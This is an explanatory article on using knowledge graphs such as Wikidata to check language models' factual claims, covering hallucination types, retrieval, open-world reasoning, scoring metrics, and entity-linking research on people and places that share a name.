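# Knowledge graphs as a check on the factual accuracy of language models

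## What is a knowledge graph, and how can it supervise a language model?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which named relations connect identified entities, such as people, places, organisations and works. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa both draw on one called Wikidata. A large language model instead learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and it stores what it picks up about the world in numerical weights that nobody can look up or correct entry by entry. Its sentences read equally well whether they are true or false. A knowledge graph can therefore serve as external supervision, a signal from outside the model that accepts, rejects or redirects its output.

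### Entities, identifiers and triples

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. *Wikidata Data Model* (Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, 2022) breaks down the triple (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), from the Wikidata entry for the physicist and chemist. In Wikidata's identifiers, this triple is (Q7186, P166, Q38104), where Q numbers stand for entities and P numbers for relations, which Wikidata calls properties. The prize has its own entry, so a program can follow the link from Curie to the prize and then to further facts. The facts within a link or two of Curie form a subgraph. Some objects, such as dates of birth, are plain values without their own entries.

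Krötzsch (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs*, a lecture on Wikidata's design, gives several reasons for identifying entities by number rather than name. A number works in every language, it stays the same when editors change the label, and Wikidata never reuses the number of a deleted entity. Numbers also distinguish entities that share a name. Hanley (2026), in *Wikidata for Historical Research*, gives the example of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser (Q39524) and an Egyptian actor with exactly the same name (Q12205892). A sentence contains only the name, so a system has to work out which number the name refers to, a task known as entity linking.

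A bare triple often leaves out important details. Wikidata lets editors add them as qualifiers, which for Curie's physics prize give the year, the other winners and the prize money. Krötzsch's example is (Tim Berners-Lee, employer, CERN) with the qualifier "end time: 1994". The triple supports the sentence "Berners-Lee worked at CERN", but a program that ignores the qualifier will also accept "Berners-Lee works at CERN". A checker needs to read each statement's rank too. According to Wikidata's *Glossary*, editors can mark a claim "deprecated" when it has a source but they consider it incorrect, which stops somebody else from adding it again in good faith.

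Volunteers build Wikidata, with help from programs that import other databases in bulk. Anyone can edit it, even without an account. It opened in October 2012 and by November 2024 held more than 1.6 billion statements on over 115 million entities. New relations, called properties, need a public proposal and something close to consensus, so there are far fewer of them than items. Odell and colleagues counted 9,953 properties and 97 million items in April 2022. The software flags suspicious entries, such as an award with no source, for editors to fix, but nobody certifies that the statements are correct. Wikidata "makes no assumptions about the correctness of statements" and shows where each one came from only if an editor has recorded it. Hanley found eight sources for Nasser's date of birth but only one, an import from English Wikipedia, for the date he became president.

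DBpedia is built more automatically. Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig started it in 2007, and its software extracts facts from Wikipedia, mainly from the infobox tables beside the articles, so an error in an infobox can pass straight into the graph. One infobox may label a field "birthplace" and another "placeofbirth", so volunteers maintain mappings that link both to a single relation. OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025) puts the current graph at 1.32 billion triples, up from 1.15 billion in the December 2022 release, although the number of entities fell from 42 million to 33 million.

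### Two senses of hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls the first kind a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. A model makes the first kind of error when it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or "Sarah Collins" as the first person to travel to Mars. In one of the survey's examples of the second kind, the model receives a passage about plastic harming marine life and, when asked about the harms, answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That answer may be true, but it is not in the passage.

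Either error can occur without the other. Suppose a passage says Marie Curie was born in Paris, when she was born in Warsaw. A model that reads the passage and answers "Paris" is faithful to it but wrong, while the correct answer, "Warsaw", would be unfaithful. A drop in one kind of error is therefore not evidence of a drop in the other.

Papers differ in the terms they use for hallucinations and in how they define them. Many use an older pair of terms, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from the text. If the text names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, naming Charles Dickens instead is intrinsic, while adding that the author finished the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic, though it may well be true. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual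 Hallucinations*, concentrate on extrinsic hallucinations that contradict or invent facts about the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use "faithfulness" only for following the user's instructions, and they count even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. It is therefore safer to check what a study compared the model's output with than to rely on its label.

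A knowledge graph is mostly relevant to the first fault, since it records claims about the world. It becomes relevant to the second when a system gives the model triples as evidence, which the model can then misreport.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model passages to read before it answers. Usually, a search component searches a collection for passages related to the user's question, and the system places the best few in the prompt with the question. These passages are the references. In some systems, another language model writes them instead.

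RAG lets a model use facts it didn't learn in training, but it can still fail in several ways. The collection may lack the answer, or the search may return a passage that is mistaken or about a different person. Even when the passage is relevant and correct, the model can distort its content while rewriting it, and Dolci and colleagues note that this problem remains when the references come from a graph. GraphRAG, which Microsoft Research introduced, is a version of RAG that adds graph structures to the retrieval step.

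### Five points at which a graph can act

Take the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" and a graph that holds the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw).

When the system receives a question about where Marie Curie was born, it matches "Marie Curie" to Q7186, looks up her place of birth and adds the triple to the prompt before the model writes anything. The model then mostly just has to phrase the answer. If the graph has no such triple, the prompt stays the same and the model answers from its weights.

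A knowledge graph can help filter the references a language model receives. Suppose a search for Marie Curie's birthplace returns a biography that gives Warsaw, an article on her daughter Irène, who was born in Paris, and a travel page that claims Marie was born in Paris. The system can set aside the article on Irène because she has a different identifier in the graph, and the travel page because it conflicts with the birthplace stored there. It then passes the biography to the model.

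A program can check a language model's draft answer against a knowledge graph. If the model writes "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the program turns the sentence into the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Paris), compares it with the graph and finds Warsaw. It can then replace "Paris" with "Warsaw" or return the draft to the model with the correct fact. This method needs only the model's output, so it works with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible.

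Dolci and colleagues group current methods by whether they consult the graph before or after generation, illustrating the difference with a question about the uses of a microwave oven. An unaided model lists real uses but wrongly adds charging electronic devices. A model that answers only from retrieved facts writes "Microwaves reheat food", which is true but incomplete. Checking afterwards lets the model write more, but every claim it makes must then be dealt with, including those the graph doesn't cover.

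A knowledge graph can guide a language model's choice of words. The model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one. Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in" it gives Paris 0.5, Warsaw 0.3 and everything else 0.2. A system with access to these numbers can favour words that match the graph. If it multiplies the weight of Warsaw by four, the weights become 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.9, and the probability of Warsaw rises to 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. A stricter system sets the probability of every word that does not match the graph to zero.

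**Training.** Developers can turn triples into sentences and train the model on them. They can also have the model answer questions and use the graph to score the answers, rewarding "Warsaw" and penalising "Paris". Both methods change the model's weights, so the model doesn't need the graph to answer users. But later corrections to the graph won't affect the model until developers retrain it.

### When the graph is silent

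All five depend on how a system treats a triple that is missing from the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing triple is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they see no train listed at 9:15 and conclude that none runs then. Under the open-world assumption, whether the triple is true is unknown, just as a person with no entry in an address book may still have an address.

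The open-world assumption is the right default for a general graph. Wikidata may contain some statements of a given kind but not others, and Krötzsch lists accepting incompleteness among the project's design principles. The two assumptions give different results even on a toy graph with two triples, (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics).

| Claim by the model | Closed world | Open world |
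|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | true | supported |
| Curie was born in Paris | false | contradicted |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | false | not covered |

The closed-world verdict in the last row is wrong. Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, but the toy graph lacks that triple.

The three verdicts follow from the open-world assumption once one asks what could ever justify "false". Absence cannot, and the triples alone cannot either, because each of them asserts something and none of them denies anything. A denial needs a rule as well. Write *G* for the triples, *R* for the rules about relations and *t* for the claim:

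- *t* is **supported** if *G* and *R* together imply *t*.
- *t* is **contradicted** if *G* and *R* together imply that *t* is false.
- *t* is **not covered** if they imply neither.

*R* contains the rules that a person has only one birthplace and that Paris and Warsaw are different cities. Together with the stored triple, these rule out Paris. No such rule exists for prizes, since a person can win several, so the physics prize has no bearing on the chemistry prize. A person can also have several citizenships, and the biographical record *Marie Curie* lists France, Poland and the Russian Empire. A checker that treats every mismatch as a contradiction will reject true statements about relations that can have several values.

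Sometimes a graph does contain grounds for rejecting a claim. Wikidata editors can enter "no value" to record, for example, that a person had no children. This differs from "unknown value", which means that a value exists but nobody knows what it is. A graph can also record how many items a list should have. The entry for the states of the USA gives their number as 50, so a program that finds 50 of them can treat that list as complete and reject a fifty-first.

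"Supported" means only that the graph agrees with the claim, and the graph may be wrong. Dolci and colleagues divide the cases a little differently, into supported, unsupported and uncertain claims. They count a claim as uncertain if several graphs disagree about it or no graph mentions it. They handle opinions separately, since no triple could settle whether the microwave is the best kitchen appliance.

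Designers must then decide what a system should do with a claim that the graph does not cover. Dolci and colleagues propose keeping the claim, with a warning to the user and an estimate of how plausible it is given similar triples. A system that deletes every such claim in effect returns to the closed-world assumption. This does little harm in what Dolci and colleagues call a closed-knowledge setting, where the source is complete enough to answer any question that comes up, but general-purpose chatbots often work outside such settings.

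### How studies score answers

Three scores recur in this field. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation, which typically means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. With "Warsaw" as the reference answer:

- "warsaw." scores 1.
- "Warsaw, Poland" scores 0, although it is correct.

F1 gives partial credit for words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. Precision *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of words in the reference that occur in the model's answer, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

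- "Warsaw, Poland" against "Warsaw": *P* = 1/2, *R* = 1, so F1 = 0.67.
- "7 November 1876" against "7 November 1867": *P* = *R* = 2/3, so F1 is again 0.67, although the date is wrong.

Researchers also use F1 to evaluate tools that pick things out, such as a program that flags false claims. Precision is then the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the program flagged.

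Neither score suits a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims. FActScore splits such an answer into individual facts, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and calculates the share that the source supports.

- "Curie was a chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867, who won three Nobel Prizes" contains four facts, of which three have support, so it scores 0.75.
- "Curie was a chemist" contains one fact and scores 1.

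The second answer scores higher because it contains fewer facts, so a FActScore means little without the number of facts it is based on. The score also treats each fact as either supported or unsupported, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model as much as a false one. The metric therefore makes the closed-world assumption too.

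## How does a system decide which person or place a name refers to?

Before a system can check a claim about Michael Jordan against a graph, it has to work out which Michael Jordan the claim is about. Wikipedia has articles on several, including the basketball player and a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. Entity linking has four steps: the system finds the names in a text, lists the graph entries that each name could refer to, scores those entries, and links the name to the best one or leaves it unlinked. The last two steps are called entity disambiguation, and many studies test only those, on texts where annotators have already marked the names. If the link is wrong, every fact the system looks up will be about the wrong entity.

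### Finding names and listing candidates

A system can mistake ordinary words for names. *Toward Socially-Infused Information Extraction* (2016) describes a system for Twitter messages that took "sec" in "I'm a be in Miami for sec" for the Southeastern Conference, a college sports league. Language models can also link too many words. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Entity Disambiguation via Fusion Entity Decoding*, gave GPT-4 news passages along with candidate entries, and it linked words such as "spoon" and "pasta", which the test's annotators had not counted as entities. Only 33% of its links matched the annotators', though it found 61% of theirs.

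The system then needs a shortlist, because closely comparing every entity in a graph the size of Wikidata would take far too long. It can get one from keyword search, a table of the link texts that lead to each Wikipedia article, or vector search. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) keeps the top 16 entries.

If the right entry isn't on the shortlist, no scoring method can select it. ZELDA, a collection of nine standard tests, comes with its own candidate lists. According to Wang and colleagues, these contain the right entry for 89% of names on average, but for only 57% in the test built around people and things with a more famous namesake. A longer list is more likely to include the right entry but makes the choice harder. *LELA* (2026) reports this trade-off and finds that larger language models perform better with long lists.

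### Popularity times fit

A simple rule scores an entry *e*, given a name *m* and its context *c*, by multiplying two numbers:

score(*e*) = prior(*m*, *e*) × fit(*c*, *e*)

The prior is how often people mean *e* when they write *m*. Researchers usually estimate it by counting links on Wikipedia and the wider web. If 95 of every 100 links with the text "Michael Jordan" lead to the athlete, his prior is 0.95. The fit is how well the surrounding words suit the entry. If the fit is proportional to the probability of those words when the writer means *e*, the rule is Bayes' theorem, and dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives probabilities.

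Take the question "Where did Michael Jordan teach machine learning?", with illustrative numbers:

| Entry | Prior | Fit | Prior × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 28% |
| Computer scientist | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.0240 | 72% |

The calculation leaves out the other Michael Jordans, who share the remaining 0.02 of the prior. The athlete is about 32 times as popular as the computer scientist, so the system chooses the computer scientist only if the context favours him by more than about 32 to 1. Here the context favours him by 80 to 1, so the system chooses him.

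"Where was Michael Jordan born?" fits the athlete and the scientist equally well, so the fit cancels out and the athlete's probability is 0.95/0.98, or about 97%. Someone who wanted the scientist's birthplace will almost certainly get the athlete's.

Always choosing the most frequent entry for a name does surprisingly well on standard tests. In *ChatEL*, Ding, Zeng and Weninger (2024) found that this method got an average F1 of 75.4 out of 100 over ten datasets, against 79.5 for their own system built on GPT-4. But this method is wrong whenever the writer means a less common entry. Language models have a similar weakness even though they aren't told how common each entry is. Polat and colleagues found that, in several news reports of football matches, the model linked "England" to the country, although its shortlist included the England national football team.

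### Declining to link

All sixteen entries may be wrong, so a system needs a way to leave a name unlinked. If it gives each entry a probability, a designer can set a threshold below which it makes no link. This prevents links when the top entries have similar probabilities, but not when the system is confident and wrong. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the system would leave the name unlinked in the machine-learning question, where its best guess is right, and would link the name to the athlete at 97% in the birthplace question, where that may well be wrong.

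Systems that prompt a language model usually add "none of these" to the options. That option has to cover both people who have no entry in the graph and people whose entry the search missed. Polat and colleagues measured the second case and found that keyword search left the right entry off the shortlist for 9.6% of names. In these cases, GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, correctly chose "none of these" about 45% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong entry. Across all names, "none of these" was correct about three-quarters of the times the model chose it.

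Models also decline to pick an entry when they should pick one. Ding and colleagues sorted the roughly 6,900 errors that ChatEL made on their ten datasets. In about 2,460, the model answered "none" even though the right entry was on the list. In about 1,000 others, the model picked an entry even though the right one was missing. In one of these, which concerned an official at the Iranian Ministry of Defense, the shortlist contained the ministries of Israel, Mexico, Japan, the United Kingdom and Argentina. The model chose Japan's even though it had correctly described the ministry as Iran's.

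For a fact checker, a wrong link is worse than a needless "none", which only leaves a claim unchecked. A wrong link can lead the checker to reject a true claim or approve a false one.

### Ways of measuring the fit

An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, converts the name and its context into one vector and each entry's description into another. The system usually scores the fit by their dot product, multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. Suppose the vectors are (0.1, 0.9) for the machine-learning question, (0.9, 0.1) for the athlete and (0.2, 0.9) for the computer scientist. The athlete scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the scientist scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83, so the scientist is the better match. Real vectors have hundreds of positions or more.

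The system can compute the entry vectors in advance, so it can search millions of them quickly. But the encoder compresses each description without access to the question, so it may discard a detail that would have distinguished two similar people. The vectors for the 6 million pages of English Wikipedia also take up about 24 gigabytes of storage.

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, a system that reads the text and writes the title of the matching Wikipedia article one piece at a time. It scores each article by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in its title. A model that writes freely may produce a title that doesn't exist, so GENRE keeps all valid titles in a prefix tree, a branching structure that shows which pieces may come next. After "Michael Jordan", the tree allows the title to end or to continue with "(footballer)",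 but not with "(astronaut)", because Wikipedia has no such article.

Constraining GENRE's output improves its accuracy considerably. It averaged an F1 of 88.8 over six tests when it could write only titles from a shortlist, 85.1 when it could write any Wikipedia title, and 79.6 with no constraint. Adding a new entity requires only its title. However, GENRE doesn't use entity descriptions, so it has little information for distinguishing similar titles. FusionED, which Wang and colleagues built, pairs the text with each candidate's description before writing the title. Among the most ambiguous names in a test drawn from Wikipedia, where the right entry had a prior of 0.3 to 0.4, FusionED chose correctly 85.0% of the time and GENRE 79.7%.

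A system can use relations in the graph to choose between candidates, because names that occur together often belong to related entities. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK". Each first name alone could refer to thousands of people. But if the graph contains the triple (Angelina Jolie, father, Jon Voight), those two candidates are much more plausible together than either is separately. A system can score each combination of entries by adding their individual scores and a bonus for every pair that is close together in the graph. Some of the earlier systems that Vollmers and colleagues review measure closeness with vectors computed from the graph.

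The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of names. Four names with ten candidates each give 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, which is why *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey on building knowledge bases, treats the task as a combinatorial problem. The method also depends on the graph having the relevant triples, and it doesn't help when a text contains only one name.

**Prompting a language model.** ChatEL first collects ten candidates using link counts and vector search. It then prompts a language model to describe what the name represents in the text, for example that Tim Cook represents the CEO of Apple. Finally, it gives the model a multiple-choice question, in which the model picks "none" or one of the candidates based on the opening sentence of each one's Wikipedia article. Removing the second step lowered the average F1 on eight datasets from 80.6 to 74.7.

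*EntGPT* (Ding, Poudel and colleagues, 2024) used the same three steps with GPT-3.5 and raised its average score on six tests from 74.9 with a plain prompt to 81.9. Training the model on news articles with marked entities raised the average to 87.9. Because prompting a large model about every name can be wasteful, *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) uses the candidates' scores, such as the two highest, to separate easy names from hard ones.

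### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems tend to combine these designs, using a fast search to make the shortlist and a language model to choose from it. Polat and colleagues evaluated such combinations on the nine ZELDA tests. VERBALIZED, in the table below, is a trained system that compares vectors. The right-hand column covers entities with a more famous namesake.

| System | Average F1, nine tests | F1, less famous namesakes |
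|---|---|---|
| VERBALIZED alone | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| Keyword search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| VERBALIZED search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5 | 83.8 |

The first and third rows use the same vectors, so the 6.2-point difference between them comes from letting the language model choose. FusionED averaged 78.7 on these tests in 2024. The tests are all in English. GPT-5.4-mini is far from the strongest model now available, so higher scores are possible.

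In *AGNUS LLM*, Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025) looked into three of the reasons to be careful with such scores. They did so while building AGNUS, a system for open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The order in which candidates are listed can affect the result. When the same candidates were shuffled ten times, the F1 of a Qwen model ranged from 57.6 to 72.8, a spread of 15.2 points. AGNUS gives all candidates the same range of position numbers and stops the model from relating one candidate to another, so none of them comes first. The scores are then the same for every order, and the average barely changes. The 15.2-point spread comes from an unusual setup in which the system just picks the candidate with the highest probability under the model. In the normal setup, two runs without the fix differed by 3.7 points on average over five tests, which is still as large as many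 of the improvements that papers report.

A model can also invent entries. To prevent this, AGNUS blocks every word piece that doesn't continue one of the listed candidates, much as GENRE does with its prefix tree. When the researchers removed the block from a Llama 3 model, average F1 fell from 67.0 to 61.8, even though they matched each answer outside the list to the most similar candidate. The block guarantees that the chosen entry exists, but not that it is correct. AGNUS also can't decline to answer, because it always picks one of its ten candidates.

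The last is contamination, where the test may have been in a model's training data. The popular AIDA test, for instance, consists of Reuters news articles that have been public for years. When Noullet and colleagues hid the candidates from a Mistral model and matched each of its answers to the nearest candidate, it scored 95.3 on the ACE2004 test, against 95.5 for the full system. The model had clearly learned most of the answers already, either from the test itself or from other training text.

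The researchers also had another model rewrite AIDA with different but similar names. With the simple method of picking the most probable candidate, Mistral's score fell from 38.2 to 22.8, which suggests contamination. The full AGNUS system's score barely changed, from 86.7 to 86.3, but the new test may be easier, and that could hide a real loss. The rewrite replaced "Mika", for example, with full names such as "Ayrton Senna", and WAT, a system from 2014, scored 86.4 on the new version against 69.9 on the original.

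The answer keys contain errors as well. Ding and colleagues reviewed the EntGPT answers that were marked wrong and estimated that about a third were errors in the key. In one case, they preferred the model's "Nazi Germany" to the official answer "Germany". A lead of a point or two on these tests therefore means little. The six-point gain from adding a language model is harder to dismiss, especially because it is even larger for the less famous namesakes.

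### Place names

Many places share a name, and a place name can also stand for a university, a team or an airport. Wang and colleagues discuss the tweet "I'm going home to Wisconsin". GPT-4 linked "Wisconsin" to the state, but the writer may have meant the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Suppose the state has a prior probability of 0.90 and the university 0.06, and that the tweet fits the university slightly better, at 0.5 against 0.3. Multiplying prior by fit gives 0.27 for the state and 0.03 for the university. The state still gets 90% of the total, because "going home" is too weak a clue to overcome the difference in popularity.

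Information from outside the text can help. The 2016 Twitter study used the author's social connections to decide whether "Memphis" meant the city in Tennessee or the Memphis Grizzlies, a basketball team. Knowing the type of entity helps too. In *WikiGUM* (2021), a collection of texts that people linked to Wikipedia by hand, annotators had to link "JFK" to the airport wherever an earlier pass had labelled it a place. But nearby names can mislead a system. In a test sentence that mentions the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, the prompted version of EntGPT linked "Farnborough" to the establishment, while the trained version correctly chose the town in Hampshire.

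Systems can choose among places with the same name by using a gazetteer, a database that records where each place is and which larger place contains it. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, built one with 51,249 places, in which 17.1% of the names were ambiguous. They compared two ways of searching it with vectors. One takes the closest vector match anywhere in the world. The other works down from continents to countries, provinces and cities, keeping the best candidates at each level and searching only within those.

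The search by levels was much better at finding the right country. With an encoder called BGE, its accuracy on news about disease outbreaks rose from 26% to 84%. The measure is lenient, since it accepts "Australia" as an answer for Sydney. Results for exact locations were mixed. On the same articles, the share of BGE's answers within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the right spot rose from 12% to 47%, but for another encoder, EmbeddingGemma, the share fell from 47% to 36% on newspaper articles full of small towns. Horde-Vo and colleagues suspect that encoders represent provinces and districts poorly. If the search discards the right province, it can no longer reach the town. Checking a claim about a town's population requires identifying the town, not just its country.

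Training a language model for the task seems to work better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a fine-tuned Llama 2 model writes the full administrative name of a place, such as "Paris, Lamar County, Texas, United States", and an ordinary map service looks it up. The system placed 90% of names within 161 kilometres of the correct location in one test, and 98% in another test with less ambiguous names.

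A language model can also look up a name itself. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026), a model searches the gazetteer GeoNames, optionally within a single country, then selects an entry and gives its reasons. This method inherits any biases in which places GeoNames covers. Historical names pose another problem. WikiGUM's annotators linked "Jorvik", the Viking name for York, to an article on Scandinavian York because the modern city was not quite the same thing.

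### Why short questions are harder than documents

A document usually contains several clues, and the scoring rule multiplies the effects of independent clues. Suppose each clue favours the computer scientist over the athlete by 6 to 1. After one clue, the computer scientist's score is 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 against the athlete's 0.95, which gives him a probability of 16%. After two clues his score is 1.08 and his probability is 53%, and after three his probability is 87%. An article about him would supply dozens of clues, but a question may supply only one or none, in which case the prior determines which person is chosen.

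Wang and colleagues show the effect with a news story about Jack Charlton, the English footballer who managed Ireland. One sentence reads "That is why this is so emotional a night for me, Charlton said." FusionED linked the name to his brother Bobby when given only that sentence, but to Jack when also given the start of the article. Documents also tend to give a full name before shortening it, and they mention other people and places whose relations in the graph can help, while a question often has just one name.

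Short texts are less of a problem when the names in them are distinctive. Using keyword search and GPT-5.4-mini, Polat and colleagues got an F1 of 94.3 on Reddit posts, 89.1 on news articles and 85.2 on tweets. Keyword search alone ranked the right entry first for 94% of the names in the Reddit posts, compared with 65% in the news articles.

One remedy is to expand names before linking them. Vollmers and colleagues ask a language model to do this using the sentence around each name, so that "Angelina" becomes "Angelina Jolie" and "AK" becomes "Alaska". They ignore expansions of words the system had not marked as names, and after linking they discard any title that Wikipedia doesn't have. These checks catch invented titles but not a real title that belongs to the wrong person. Expansion also depends on context. "Angelina", "Brad" and "Jon" are easier to identify when they appear together,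 but "Where was Michael Jordan born?" already contains the full name and has no other clue to which man is meant.

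## What happens to answers when several people or places share a name?

Felix Grundy entered the United States Senate in 1829, and Joseph R. Grundy entered it in December 1929. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave five language models a passage on each man and asked when Senator Grundy served. GPT-4 gave both sets of dates, each with the man's full name. GPT-3.5 gave only Felix's dates, attributed them to "Senator Grundy", and did not mention the other senator. Llama 2 7B described one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

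GPT-3.5's answer describes one man without mentioning that another shares his name, so it is right about him but misleads anyone who meant the other. Llama's answer merges two identities into a description that fits nobody. The search can also fail before the model writes anything, by returning passages about only the more famous namesake, which leaves even a careful model with nothing to report about the other person. Each of these failures needs its own test, because a system can avoid one and still have another.

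### When the search finds only the famous namesake

The question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" must be about the jazz musician of that name, not the president, because only the musician has an instrument listed. But when Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, put this question to BLINK, a search system based on entity linking, it ranked the president's article first, his assassin's second and the musician's sixth.

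The question comes from their AmbER sets, which test whether a search can find the less famous of the entities that share a name. Each set covers Wikidata entities with the same name, and the one with the most Wikipedia page views counts as the famous one. A program then writes questions from facts of a kind that only one of them has, so every question gives enough information to identify its subject. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" would not qualify. There are 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, such as films and songs. Together they contain about 79,000 queries, which include questions, claims to check and blanks to fill in.

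The table gives the percentage of questions about people for which the right article came first.

| Search method | Most famous namesake | Less famous namesakes |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| DPR (compares vectors) | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| BLINK (links entities) | 40.5 | 24.6 |
| Bootleg (links entities) | 77.1 | 59.1 |

Even Bootleg got every question right in only 36.1% of the sets. DPR ranked a namesake's article above the right one for 27.0% of questions about less famous people, but for only 2.6% of those about the most famous.

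The questions were specific enough to answer. Chen and colleagues gave seven people about 120 questions, each with three articles to choose from, and they picked the right article every time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for questions about other things. For models, the main difficulty was finding the right article rather than reading it. When a model received the correct article about a film, song or other non-human subject, its F1 was 85.1 for famous subjects and 81.8 for the others. When it had to rely on DPR's search results, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4.

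These systems date from 2021, but incomplete search results were still the main problem in a test of GPT-5. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,600 questions that take several steps to answer, and half of them include an ambiguous name. One question is which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*. Two films have that title, one from 2002 and one from 2011, and a complete answer covers both. GPT-5, which could search Wikipedia, found 71% of the correct answers to the unambiguous questions and 48% of those to the ambiguous ones. The answers it listed for the ambiguous questions were usually right, with a precision of 0.91, but only 13% of its lists were exactly right and complete.

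Ambiguity may not explain the whole drop, because the ambiguous questions also had more correct answers on average (10.3 against 8.8). But the researchers did trace 71% of GPT-5's failures to information that never turned up in the search results, and only 12% to faulty reasoning. The search tool used a small encoder called e5-base, so some of the failures were due to the tool rather than GPT-5. Stronger models have also come out since.

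### When the passages cover everyone

AmbigDocs removes the search from the test by giving the model passages about all the namesakes. Lee and colleagues took names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title, and looked for pairs of passages on similar topics. Language models then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently and looked for further answers in passages about the other namesakes. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers each. The researchers sort responses into five types:

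- A complete answer gives every valid answer and says whose it is.
- A partial answer does this for some of the namesakes.
- An ambiguous answer gives one valid answer without saying whose it is.
- A merged answer gives several without separating the people.
- The model may also give no answer.

They consider merged answers the most harmful. An ambiguous answer can be useful when nearly everyone who uses the name means the same person.

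One of their scores gives credit for an answer only to the extent that the model also says which person it belongs to. With a single passage, all five models scored between 0.70 and 0.80. With passages on all the namesakes, GPT-4 scored 0.47, Llama 2 13B 0.24 and GPT-3.5 0.23. The models could find each fact but often confused the people with one another. When the researchers used an ordinary search instead, an average of only 1.2 of the five passages it returned were needed, and GPT-4's score fell to 0.27.

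*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces WhoQA, a test built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Its questions are simpler but often involve more namesakes. For example, the answer to "What is George Washington's occupation?" has to cover a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The test has 5,152 questions, each with two to eight distinct answers (3.25 on average), and two annotators checked the supporting passages. Pham and colleagues tried three conditions: the model saw one passage at a time, all the passages with no warning, or all the passages with some worked examples and a warning that the passages conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged so that questions with few and many answers count equally.

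| Model | One passage | All, no warning | All, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

Models with similar scores can behave differently. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 of each model's worst responses. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99% of its worst responses, often explaining that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% and often picked one person instead, which the researchers consider worse.

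However, WhoQA marks a response as correct if it contains all the expected answers, regardless of whom the model attributes them to. "George Washington was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist" would pass. The test therefore detects when a model silently picks one person, but not when it merges several people into one, so Llama 3's 83.8% does not show that it distinguished between the men.

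In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. A response counted as correct only if it contained every valid answer and no wrong one. When given passages, Llama 3.3 70B met this standard on 54.2% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B on 41.2%. Without passages, none exceeded 4.3%, because they tended to give a single answer. The scoring differs from that used in 2024, so comparing the two sets of results does not show whether models have improved.

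The number of passages about each person also affects the answer. For 200 questions with two valid answers each, Wang and colleagues kept one passage for one answer and raised the number for the other from one to three. Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8%, apparently because it was more likely to leave out the answer with fewer passages. Famous people usually have more written about them, so an ordinary web search would tend to produce this imbalance.

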